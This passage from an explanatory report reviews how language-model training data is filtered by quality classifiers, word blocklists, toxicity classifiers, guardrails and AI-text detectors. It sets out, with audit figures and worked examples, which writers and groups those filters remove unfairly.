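Crawled text can misrepresent how people talk. About 12% of the C4 documents labelled as AAL share a run of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. The readers judged that 51% of the texts with AAL features were probably not written by AAL speakers. Most of those seemed machine-generated, and others came from company accounts imitating Black slang to sell things. The readers also marked 24.5% of the AAL texts as reinforcing stereotypes, but rarely agreed on which ones. Simply raising the share of AAL in a corpus could therefore teach a model more caricature. C4 still contains these texts, even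 after a list of banned words was used to remove others.

### A similar filter for images

Developers also filter the captioned pictures that train image models. For DataComp, a public collection, they used OpenAI's CLIP model to rate how well each caption fits its picture and kept the top 30% of pairs. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) repeated this on 12.8 million pairs. English captions passed 48% of the time, more often than captions in any other common language. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than those with other identity terms. Among pictures of one person, those that software labelled as male outnumbered those labelled as female by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", because the filter removes more of what was already scarce. The software guessed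 gender from faces, which it sometimes gets wrong.

### The case for heavy filtering

None of these audits measures what developers would lose by filtering less. A filter that discards nine pages in ten leaves little text for a large model, so Fang and colleagues tested whether repeating the remaining text could make up for the loss. They trained some models on up to ten passes through DCLM-baseline and others on one pass through RefinedWeb, the collection it came from, which is ten times larger. With the same total number of training tokens, the models that saw the filtered text ten times did better on an average of 22 tests. The result held across several sizes of training run, the largest with a 12.6-billion-parameter model and 252 billion tokens.

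The repetition worked only with an adjustment to training. A model that sees the same text too often begins to memorise it. Developers can counter this with weight decay, which pulls the model's internal numbers towards zero during training. At the usual setting, ten passes through the filtered text gave a score of 0.489. Doubling the weight decay raised it to 0.523, while a single pass through ten times as much filtered text gave 0.550. At this scale, repeating filtered text was therefore less effective than using more of it, but more effective than adding the pages that the filter rejected.

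This is strong evidence for developers who want the best scores from a given amount of computing. It also removes a practical argument for keeping more voices, that developers will run out of text and have to relax their filters. Fang and colleagues think, however, that if text becomes much scarcer than computing power, repeating the wider collection a few times will probably beat repeating the narrow one many times. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) applies the approach to German, using a subset of pages with top marks for both coherence and information and at least 3 for educational value.

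Stricter filtering has not always produced better models. Gao trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on equal amounts of text from a GPT-3-style filter set to six levels of strictness. Average accuracy on 13 tests rose and then fell as the filter discarded more. Gao suspects that a score stops measuring quality once a developer relies on it too heavily, and tested this by tracking two kinds of good writing that the filter had not learned from. The share of pages resembling novels held steady until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. The share resembling medical abstracts declined even sooner. DCLM's classifier learned from different examples and worked well when it kept only 10% of documents, which suggests that the best strictness depends on the filter.

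Fang and colleagues also found a quality signal that doesn't depend on wording. Within DCLM-baseline, pages with many copies elsewhere tended to be better training text. When they kept only documents with at least seven duplicates, and one copy of each, they removed over 96% of documents and the average score on the 22 tests rose from 44.4 to 45.8. Their best selection method ranked each page by classifier score and by number of copies, then used the worse of the two ranks. If nobody had reposted the fisherman's account, it would rank near the bottom, however well written it was.

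All these results also depend on benchmarks that, like the nine Wettig and colleagues used, reveal little about dialect. Deas and colleagues point out that such benchmarks are unlikely to contain AAL.

### Why the classifiers help

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, by a team mostly at Apple, shows that, contrary to most explanations of these filters, they do not always find pages resembling the approved texts, and training on the approved texts alone does not always produce a better model than training on the filtered pages. The team trained 350-million-parameter models on the top *k* per cent of RedPajama-V2, using five different reference corpora. As *k* fell, accuracy on school science questions generally rose, but the models did not steadily improve at predicting the reference corpus. For two of the corpora, models trained on strict cuts predicted the reference corpus worse than a model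 trained on unfiltered text.

A page can get a high score largely by being unlike ordinary web text. A perfect classifier gives a page *x* the score *H*(*x*) / (*H*(*x*) + *L*(*x*)), where *H*(*x*) is how likely the page is among the approved texts and *L*(*x*) is how likely it is in the raw web. Suppose page A has *H* = 8 and *L* = 4, and page B has *H* = 2 and *L* = 0.1, in the same arbitrary units. Page A is four times as typical of the approved texts, yet it scores 0.67 and page B scores 0.95.

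This helps the developer, because ordinary web text includes so much rubbish, but it also means that the filter passes over approved texts that look like common web pages. The team divided one reference corpus into ten parts by score. As they tightened the filter, models got steadily better at predicting the top-scoring parts and much worse at predicting the lowest. In another experiment, they built an approved set large enough to train on directly, and a model trained on it got 50.1% of the science questions right. A model trained on web pages that a classifier chose for their likeness to that set got 53.8%.

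The team then tested whether a higher score means better text. They made an artificial scale of quality by scrambling the words in a growing share of documents. On that scale, training on cleaner text mostly helped models predict even the scrambled text. They found no such pattern in the classifier's scores. Models trained on pages with average scores predicted both the bottom 30% and the top 5% better than models trained on those groups. A strict cutoff would discard many pages with middling scores that are evidently useful.

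Some scores reflect accidental features of the texts a developer chose for training, such as their length. One reference corpus, OpenOrca, consists of short answers, and the classifier trained on it gave higher scores to shorter pages. Selecting the OpenOrca examples by length did not remove this preference, which disappeared only when the team also shortened the raw web pages in the training sample. The classifier trained on another reference corpus, KnowledgePile, had no such bias, and the rebuilt GPT-3 filter gave higher scores to longer articles.

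### Could a filter remove only the junk?

If the benefit comes mainly from removing bad pages, a developer could use the classifier to drop only the worst ones. This would limit the advantage of favoured groups. When Lucy and colleagues kept the top 10% of pages as scored by the GPT-3 classifier, they kept 38% of correspondents' pages, so a group with the average rate of 10% had a relative retention of 0.26 compared with correspondents. When a filter removes only the bottom 10%, an average group keeps 90% of its pages and no group can keep more than 100%, so the average group's relative retention cannot fall below 0.90 compared with any other group.

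Groups at the bottom of the ranking gain less from the lenient cut, which still removed a third of the home inspectors' pages because it used the same scores. The choice of negative examples is part of the problem. A random sample of the web contains spam, but also quilters, plumbers and people writing in dialect, and the classifier learns to mark down whatever distinguishes all of them from the approved texts. Training it on negative examples that people had confirmed were junk would be fairer. Developers could also extend the fix for length bias by including as much dialect, and as many first-person stories, among the approved texts as among the rejected ones, so that the classifier could no longer use those features to tell them apart. This is a reasonable inference from the experiment on length, but the team did not test it on dialect.

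A filter of that kind would probably give up some of the gain in test scores, because not all of the gain comes from removing junk. Wettig and colleagues' results suggest that much of FineWeb-Edu's value comes from its mix of topics and formats, which supplies more of the material that the tests cover. Some developers now openly select data to match the tests. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) rates pages by their closeness to benchmark questions and keeps the top 10% of tokens. In the Apple experiments, the best reference corpus for the science test was likewise the test's own questions.

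In principle, a developer can remove scrambled text, spam and empty pages without favoring one style of writing, but cannot expect the highest test scores from that alone. None of the experiments covered here compares a junk-only filter with a strict one on both the usual tests and dialect or everyday writing, so the size of the trade-off is unknown.

### Which of these filters are still in use

Several of the audited filters are now mainly of historical interest, while others have passed into current pipelines:

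| Filter | Audited by | Later or latest documented use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's classifier | Gururangan and colleagues; Lucy and colleagues | GPT-3 (2020) |
| Classifier for pages linked from Reddit | Lucy and colleagues; Deas and colleagues | The Pile (2021) |
| Classifier for pages cited by Wikipedia | Lucy and colleagues | The first Llama and RedPajama (2023) |
| Wikipedia perplexity | Lucy and colleagues; Deas and colleagues | *Gaperon* (2025) |
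| fastText language identifier | Lucy and colleagues; Deas and colleagues | *Olmo 3* (2025) |
| FineWeb-Edu's educational classifier | Deas and colleagues | Multilingual versions (2026) |

Gopher's rules also remain in use in some form. RefinedWeb adopted them, DCLM reproduced RefinedWeb's filtering, and *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a recent open model, describes rules that essentially follow DCLM's. Those rules removed 76% of a pool of 252.6 billion documents.

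The most detailed evidence about wealth, schooling and rural life therefore concerns a filter from 2020. Educational classifiers could score the same school newspapers higher or lower than that filter did, because they mark down any article that doesn't teach something, whether it is an election column or a restaurant review. The evidence about AAL covers filters that developers still use, and FineWeb-Edu had the lowest share of AAL of any corpus in the audit. The largest gap in the evidence concerns commercial models. Fang and colleagues note that the leading developers disclose little about how they filter, so outsiders cannot tell which of these filters, if any, shaped the models that most people use.

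## Removing text judged harmful

Quality classifiers do little to remove abuse or pornography. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) rebuilt a filter that favours Wikipedia-like pages and found that it kept about 90% of the sentences that other tools had flagged as harmful. Developers who want to remove such text therefore need separate filters.

Developers have good reason to remove harmful text from training data. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label 3 million web pages and judged 4.1% of those from Common Crawl to be toxic, most often because of sexual content. When they had six pretrained models continue the openings of web passages, 26.7% of the continuations were toxic, rising to 76% when the opening was already toxic. The team has not yet trained a model on filtered pages, so the study doesn't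 show how much filtering helps.

Mendu and colleagues also counted what they call "topical" pages, such as news reports on violence or advice on preventing suicide. In FineWeb, 10.6% of pages are topical and 3.9% are toxic. A filter that can't distinguish the two would mostly remove pages worth keeping.

### Lists of words and addresses

The simplest harm filter is a blocklist, which removes any document containing even one word on a list. The best-known blocklist was used to filter C4, a corpus that Google researchers made from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. The list was originally written to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete, and it includes "sex", "porn" and several slurs. If the Shetland fisherman quotes a crewmate's swearing in the storm, and one of the words is on the list, the filter removes his entire account.

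Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 without the blocklist and compared the two versions. The blocklist had removed 8% of the pages (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of the tokens (from 198 billion to 156 billion). The removed pages therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed, and longer pages have more chances to contain a listed word.

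Only 31% of a sample of pages the list removed fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics. Of the identity terms that Dodge and colleagues tested, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to occur on removed pages. They read 50 such pages and found that most were the kind the list was meant to catch, but judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. The list also removed 42% of pages that software labelled as African American Language, against 6.2% of those it labelled as White-aligned English, though such labels are often wrong.

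Other blocklists contain web addresses. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) uses UT1, a collection built up by schools to control internet access. Its adult section has about 3.7 million entries. Some of these are sites where users post their own material, so a harmless post can be lost because of what other people posted on the same site. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open English corpus, similarly excludes 26,123 Reddit forums that were banned or marked as unsafe for work, including any forum where more than 10% of posts carry that mark. A support group whose members mark painful posts as a courtesy could easily exceed that 10% limit.

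### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless, then scores new text. The Dolma team trained two, one for hate and one for sexual or other explicit content, and removed every sentence that scored above a threshold. A threshold of 0.4 removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text, while a threshold of 0.0004 removed between 29.1% and 34.9%. The stricter threshold generally led to better model test scores, but the team chose the lenient one because it needed the text.

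The most widely used classifier has been Perspective, a free service that Google's Jigsaw unit built to help websites moderate comments. Jigsaw's engineering manager told Tech Brew, in *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used it to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data. The service will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in language model research. Once it closes, nobody will be able to rerun the studies that relied on it.

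### Mentioning a group and attacking it

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who writes that Jews are born greedy uses the phrase, while someone who replies that the charge "Jews are born greedy" comes from medieval stereotypes mentions it. A blocklist checks only whether a word is present, so it treats both sentences the same way.

A classifier can make the same mistake for a statistical reason. In an invented example, 10% of the comments it learns from are toxic, and the word "gay" appears in 3% of the toxic ones and 0.5% of the rest. Of every 1,000 comments, 3 toxic and 4.5 harmless ones contain the word, so a comment containing it has a 40% chance of being toxic, compared with 10% for comments overall. A classifier that relies on single words will therefore rate a wedding announcement as more likely to be toxic if it contains the word "gay".

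Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested Perspective and GPT-4, then a leading model, on hateful statements and experts' replies to them. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of the replies and missed 37% of the hateful statements. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 9% and missed 20%. On replies to hate and misinformation together, GPT-4 made this error more often when it had mistaken the mention of a harmful statement for its use, wrongly flagging 15.8% of those replies and 4.5% of the others.

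Relying on particular words also lets hateful text through. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, 2025) ran over 107,000 comments through the moderation tool of the live-streaming site Twitch. The tool missed up to 94% of the hateful messages in some datasets, but when the team added slurs to such messages, it removed all of them.

Slurs are hard to filter because members of a group often reclaim them. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, compared the judgements of eight language models and moderation systems with those of community members on 300 posts containing slurs. No system's judgements reliably matched the community's, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Giving the models explicit definitions changed their explanations more than their decisions. The general-purpose models were older ones such as GPT-4o,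 so newer ones may do better. Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025), in *SLAyiNG*, found that hate-speech detectors rated queer slang from African-American and Latine communities as more toxic than queer slang with no particular ethnic association.

Some false alarms involve no group at all. *Toxicity of the Commons*, on cleaning openly licensed text, reports that existing classifiers gave high scores to passages from the Bible, perhaps because of their archaic language. Another example comes from Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, who ran seven systems on sentences from Common Crawl. Three of the systems were guardrails, models that screen what people ask a chatbot and what it answers. One sentence explains that doctors scrape a little skin off a wart to look for tiny blood clots:

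| System | What it is | Verdict on the wart sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Hatebase | List of slurs | Passed |
| C4's blocklist | List of mainly sexual words | Passed |
| Dolma's classifier | Classifier trained on labelled comments | Flagged |
| HateBERT | Classifier based on posts from banned Reddit communities | Passed |
| Llama-Guard | Meta's guardrail | Safe |
| MD-Judge | Guardrail from academic research | Safe |
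| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba's guardrail | "Controversial", as an unethical act |

A human annotator wanted to keep the sentence because people with warts might need it. Automated systems flagged a description of film characters, one of them an African-American drag queen, but the annotators would have kept that too.

### From a flagged sentence to a lost page

A false alarm does more damage when the developer removes more text with it. Dolma's filter deletes only the flagged sentence, while C4's deletes the whole page. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an audit of training corpora, also counts a whole document as toxic if a classifier flags any sentence in it. By that standard 5.75% of C4 is toxic, although a word list flags only 0.01%.

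If a classifier wrongly flags a fraction *f* of harmless sentences, and its errors are independent, a harmless page of *n* sentences has a 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ chance of at least one false alarm. With *f* at 0.5%, that chance is about 5% for 10 sentences, 63% for 200 and 92% for 500. Real errors tend to cluster on the same pages, which lowers these figures. Even so, a rule that removes a page for one flagged sentence is most likely to wrongly remove long texts, such as personal histories, court judgments and interviews. It would also remove an essay against racism for quoting one racist remark.

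Scoring the whole document at once avoids this problem. For Apertus, Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained a separate toxicity classifier for each of nine languages and removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each. The drawback of a fixed share is that it removes one document in twenty however clean a language's pages are. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) reports that the team kept documents in languages with little text without filtering them for toxicity.

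### What harm filters remove from an ordinary crawl

Stranisci and Hardmeier measured these effects on five samples of about 103,000 English documents each, taken from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot. Software found people's names in the text and matched them to Wikidata, which supplied their gender and origin. Each sample had about 128,000 such mentions, two-thirds of which were of Western men. The team applied five harm filters and two quality filters and counted the mentions each filter removed. The study's term "post-colonial" also covers minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

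| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase slur list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, used for the Pile | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Likeness to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
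| Likeness to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Four of the five harm filters removed women's names more often than men's of the same origin, while Perspective removed both at nearly the same rate. The differences were small: C4's blocklist retained Western women's names at 0.98 times the rate of Western men's. The quality filters removed far more text and showed the opposite pattern, so in a pipeline that used both kinds, the quality filters would largely determine which people stayed in the corpus.

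The average loss is small, but some women lost more. Among Western women, the harm filters most often removed pages about pornographic actors, an occupation that was not among the five most common before filtering. A developer may well want to remove those pages, but the study doesn't show how many were pornography and how many were, say, interviews about working conditions. It also covers only people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry, and it measures what others write about them rather than what they write themselves.

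Different filters flag different text. The most frequent matches for C4's list included "sex", "porn" and "dick", which is also a man's name. Hatebase's included "slave", "blacks" and the phrase "married to". Of the 2,649 sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged, profanity-check flagged only 36%. A developer who applies several of these filters will therefore remove much more text than any one of them would.

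Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones disclose less about harm filtering than those from a few years earlier. For example, they found no mention of it in the reports on DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2.

### How far the 2026 audit can be trusted

Stranisci and colleagues report much larger gaps between groups. They looked for words and names that indicate gender or region of origin, and calculated how often each system flagged the sentences that contained them:

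| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase slur list | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

According to the study, these rates cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they don't show that C4's blocklist removes three-quarters of the web's sentences about transgender people. In the ordinary sample above, the same list removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of mentions.

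Selecting sentences in this way can even create a gap where none exists. In this invented example, the blocklist treats two groups identically:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences on the web | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the blocklist | 200 | 200 |
| Flagged only by other filters | 60 | 210 |
| Blocklist's share of all flagged sentences | 77% | 49% |
| Share of the group's sentences flagged by any filter | 2.6% | 4.1% |

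The fourth row almost reproduces the published figures, even though its blocklist removes 2% of each group's sentences and group B loses more overall. The published rates also conflict with the study's description of its sample. If each sentence had triggered at least one filter, the four filters' rates for a group would add up to at least 100%. For cisgender mentions they add up to 77.3%, so either the sample or the rates must differ from what the study describes.

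The most striking regional result is for Central America, where C4's blocklist flagged 99.3% of mentions and Llama-Guard 95.9%, against 26.2% for other regions. The study doesn't give the number of sentences behind these figures, only that each region it analysed had at least 50 and that all regions together had 9,975. But HateBERT flagged 0.4% of the Central American sentences and Hatebase 0.2%, which is possible only if there were at least about 450. Such uniform rates look more like the result of repeated text, perhaps from a few pornographic sites, than of a general tendency to flag mentions of Guatemalans or Hondurans. The study doesn't report how many websites the sentences came from, and it calculates its margins of error as if every sentence were independent.

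Its human judgements also need careful interpretation. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that filters had flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails had flagged. The sample was deliberately weighted towards sentences on which the systems disagreed. It probably left out many of the plainest cases of abuse and pornography, so the error rate among all flagged sentences is probably lower. The students gave the same answer 85% of the time, but because both usually answered "keep", they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.46. Some of the disagreement was about values. Annotators wanted to remove some advertisements for sex work because the wording treated women as goods, and to keep others so that sex workers would remain visible.

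Several findings survive these objections. The study ran all seven systems on the same sentences, so it shows that they flag different things, and that two of the guardrails agree moderately well with C4's crude list of sexual words (a kappa of about 0.5 each). It also shows that filters flag a good deal of harmless text, including medical advice. Data from the ordinary crawl independently support the finding that harm filters remove mentions of women more often than mentions of men. No such figure exists for transgender people. Dodge and colleagues compared filtered with unfiltered pages and found that C4's blocklist removed pages about sexual orientation at an especially high rate. This makes a similar loss likely for transgender people, but its size is unknown.

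## Finding and removing machine-written pages

Quality and harm filters judge what a page contains. Since chatbots became common, developers have also had a reason to reject pages that no person wrote, because repeated training on model output can make later models worse. The usual tool is an AI-text detector, a program that estimates whether a text came from a language model. If it misses a machine-written page, a little more machine prose stays in the corpus. It can also wrongly flag a human-written text as machine-written, which removes somebody's writing. The share of human-written texts it wrongly flags is called its false positive rate.

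### How much of the web is synthetic

The most careful estimate so far comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026, and counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words). They estimate that language models had written or edited the text on 23.6% of such pages by August 2026. Since January 2025 the share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

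| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated share synthetic |
|---|---|
| On the most connected sites | 11.6% |
| On the least connected sites | 27.5% |
| In English only | 32.8% |
| In English and another language | 20.2% |
| With no English | 17.0% |
| On .com | 29.5% |
| On .org | 14.6% |
| On .edu | 6.1% |
| On .gov | 5.8% |

The team measures a site's connectedness by its PageRank, a score that rises with the number of domains linking to the site, with links from high-scoring domains counting more. The differences between groups mostly remain when the team compares pages that are similar in length, language and type of site.

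These figures include pages that a person wrote and a model then edited. If the Shetland fisherman had asked a chatbot to tidy up his account of the storm, the edited version could count as synthetic, even though he lived through the storm and wrote the original account.

To estimate such shares, a developer has to correct a detector's results, because detectors miss some synthetic pages and wrongly flag some human ones. Suppose a detector flags a share *q* of all pages, a share *r* of the synthetic ones and a share *f* of the human ones. If the true synthetic share is *p*, then *q* = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*, so *p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*). With *q* at 20%, *r* at 72% and *f* at 4.5%, the true share is about 23%.

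Visokay and colleagues built a more elaborate model on the same principle. Its error rates vary by language, and its false-positive rate also varies by text length and type of site. They estimated *f* by running their detectors on crawls from before 2022, when hardly anyone published model output, so nearly every flag had to be a mistake. They estimated *r* using text known to be synthetic.

The estimate's main weakness is its assumption about how these error rates have changed over time. Most versions of the model gave between 22.3% and 24.2%, but holding the error rates constant raised the estimate to 27.7%. In a pilot on part of the data, letting the false positive rate drift gradually gave a final share anywhere between 9% and 22%. The steep rise and the ranking of sites by connectedness are therefore more certain than the 24% figure. The non-English figure is especially uncertain. It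 ranged from 13.3% to 18.4%, because the labelled test texts cover few languages and come from models of about 2023.

### Why other counts are lower or higher

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, reports that 10% of English pages in a July 2026 crawl showed signs of being written or substantially edited by AI. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%.

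Both figures can be right, because a crawl contains many old pages. If a quarter of the pages were recent, and the detector flagged 35% of those and 1% of the rest, it would flag just under 10% overall. This calculation is only rough. According to the methodology for Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and those pages are not a random subset. News articles and blog posts probably have dates more often than shop pages.

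The gap between Pew's 10% and the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English-only pages is harder to explain, since both teams ran the same detector, Open Pangram, on the same archive. Pew reported the share of pages flagged and did not adjust for synthetic pages the detector missed. It also included pages with very little text. Pew used Common Crawl's plain text, which can contain menus, while Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text first. The teams also set different thresholds.

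Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would flag roughly 13–19% of all English pages if the main text were not extracted first. They describe this range as bracketing Pew's 10%, but all of it lies above 10%, so part of the gap remains unexplained. Their own definition is more useful for training data because developers, like them, extract the main text and drop very short pages. The two studies agree on the ranking of sites. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI writing on about 9% of .com pages in 2026, compared with about 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

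### Two ways to spot a machine

Open Pangram is a classifier made by training a language model on many examples of human, AI-edited and AI-generated text. The model learned features that distinguish the three, some of which readers can see. On pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes are about twice as frequent as they were in early 2023, and so are words that chatbots favour, such as "delve" and "tapestry". A classifier combines many weaker signals of this kind, and it can misclassify any kind of human writing that was rare among its examples.

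Binoculars, another open detector, relies on predictability and needs no labelled examples. It uses two language models. It measures how improbable the page's words are under one model, then divides this by how improbable the words that the other model predicts at each point are under the first. If the predicted words score 3.0, a page whose own words score 2.7 has a ratio of 0.9, which suggests a machine wrote it, while a page that scores 3.6 has a ratio of 1.2, which suggests a person did. Dividing adjusts for odd subjects, which make any text about them hard to predict, even a model's. Cruder detectors flag predictable text without this adjustment.

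People can also write text that is as predictable as a chatbot's answer. Someone writing in a second language may rely on common words and set phrases, and a lab report or a council notice follows a fixed form. A detector that removes predictable text puts this writing at risk. A perplexity filter such as *CCNet*'s instead discards the pages that a model predicts least accurately, so a developer who used both would put dialect at risk as well as plain, formulaic prose.

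The two kinds of detector make different mistakes on ordinary web pages. These are the shares of pre-2022 pages that each one flagged, nearly all of them wrongly:

| Pages from before 2022 | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| English only, on .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| English only, on .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| English only, 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| English only, 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
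| English and another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |

The team had set the English thresholds to give a false positive rate of 1% on human test texts, so a detector's advertised error rate can be several times too low for the web. If a developer removed everything that Open Pangram flagged, 71.5% of the human pages labelled as being in two languages would stay, compared with 95.5% of those in English only, a relative retention of 0.75. The false alarms cluster within sites, which suggests that website templates trigger many of them. Common Crawl's language label can also come from a menu or a footer, so many of these pages are probably not bilingual writing, but the filter would still remove the ones that Open Pangram flagged.

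Binoculars looks much safer for human writers, but partly because it flags so few texts. It flagged only 8–13% of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged. It flagged 34% of essays that people had written with a model, while Open Pangram flagged 94%.

Pangram 4, a commercial product from the makers of Open Pangram, is a better detector. It flagged only 2 of 20,100 pre-2022 pages, and figures from Visokay and colleagues imply that it caught about 87% of the synthetic texts in a large English test set. However, Pangram charges by the word, and the cost kept the team from running the detector on their whole sample, which is tiny compared with a training corpus. The company gave the team research credits but had no say in the study.

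Outside English, detectors mostly err by missing synthetic text. Open Pangram caught 36% of the machine-written test texts in other languages, about half its rate on fully machine-written English, and Pangram 4 caught 71%. A developer who relied on Open Pangram would miss a larger share of the synthetic text in other languages than in English. More than half of the non-English pages in the sample are in languages the team had no test texts for, so nobody knows the error rates there.

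### What a small error rate costs

If 27.5% of pages on the least connected sites are synthetic, a sample of 10,000 pages from those sites would contain 2,750 synthetic pages and 7,250 human ones. If a detector caught 90% of the synthetic pages and the developer removed everything it flagged, 2,475 synthetic pages would be removed.

| False positive rate | Human pages removed | Human share of all removed pages | Synthetic share of the pages kept |
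|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 3% | 3.7% |
| 4.5% | 326 | 12% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 725 | 23% | 4.0% |

At a false positive rate of 10%, nearly a quarter of the removed pages were written by humans. The third detector removes ten times as many human-written pages as the first. But the remaining pages look almost equally clean in all three cases, so a developer who checks only the finished corpus would see no reason to prefer the first detector.

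As with labels for rare languages, mistakes make up a larger share of removals when the target is scarce, so a detector does the least good per human page lost on the cleanest parts of the web. On .edu sites, where 6.1% of pages are synthetic, the same detector with a false positive rate of 1% would remove 549 synthetic pages and 94 human ones of every 10,000 pages, so about 15% of its removals would be mistakes.

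A low average false positive rate can also hide a high rate for one group. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 20% of one group's pages and 1% of everyone else's. If that group wrote 5% of the human-written pages, the overall false positive rate would be just under 2%, but about half of the human-written pages removed would be theirs.

### Whose writing detectors flag

The concern about unequal errors goes back to a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues. It found that widely used detectors labelled as machine-written more than half of a set of essays by learners of English taking TOEFL, a test for non-native speakers, according to *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025). Turnitin, which sells a detector, replied that its own product treated learners differently only on texts under 300 words. Detectors have changed a great deal since 2023, but *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026)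 cites a 2026 comparison of sixteen systems in which learners' essays were still labelled machine-written more often.

*BAID* covers many more groups. It pairs about 208,000 human texts with versions that GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 3.7 rewrote, and runs four open detectors on both. It reports precision for each group, meaning the share of texts labelled human that people wrote, and describes these as results on human texts only. But precision would always be 100% in a pool with no machine text. The figures for one detector, Desklib, make sense if the pool also held an equal number of machine versions. In that case, precision depends on an artificial half-and-half mix and is a poor guide to a crawl.

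The useful figure is recall, which here means the share of human texts that the detector labels as human. Subtracting it from 100% gives the false positive rate. For Desklib, this produces:

| Texts | Human versions wrongly flagged | Machine versions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Essays by students learning English | 23% | 99% |
| Essays by other students | 15% | 99% |
| Blog posts by teenagers | 8% | 49% |
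| Blog posts by people in their forties | 20% | 62% |
| Short messages in Standard American English | 65% | 88% |
| Short messages in Singaporean English | 74% | 67% |
| Short messages in African American Language (AAL) | 80% | 66% |

On messages in AAL and Singaporean English, Desklib flagged people more often than it flagged the models imitating them, so it did worse than chance at telling them apart. However, the messages come from different collections and may differ in subject and length as well as dialect. They are also mostly tweets and text messages, and detectors are unreliable on very short texts in any variety. The blog posts are closer to what a web crawl contains, and on those the detector erred more often with older writers.

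Of the other three detectors, Radar wrongly flagged 37% of learners' essays and 35% of other students', a much smaller gap than Desklib's. The results printed for E5 and ZipPy don't show which group fares worse, because those for the human texts and those for the machine texts imply opposite answers. None of the three detectors can confirm the dialect results either. Radar's dialect figures contradict each other, and E5 and ZipPy caught almost none of the machine-written messages, so they would naturally flag few human-written ones too.

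Race and dialect also need to be considered separately. All four detectors flagged Black students' essays slightly less often than white students' essays. These were school essays, presumably in fairly standard English, so the result doesn't contradict Desklib's errors on AAL. It suggests that the risk of being flagged depends more on how a text is written than on who wrote it. The exception is the 184 essays by American Indian and Alaska Native students, which all four detectors flagged more often than white students' essays. Desklib flagged 35% of them, compared with 14% of white students' essays.

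### Academic, autistic and Russian writing

In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) compared two versions of the same text instead of texts by different people. They obtained 135,389 manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company, and the versions its native-speaking editors returned. Any flag on the 104,752 manuscripts from before ChatGPT counts as a false positive. Across 13 detectors, the false positive rate ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for one of the crude predictability measures.

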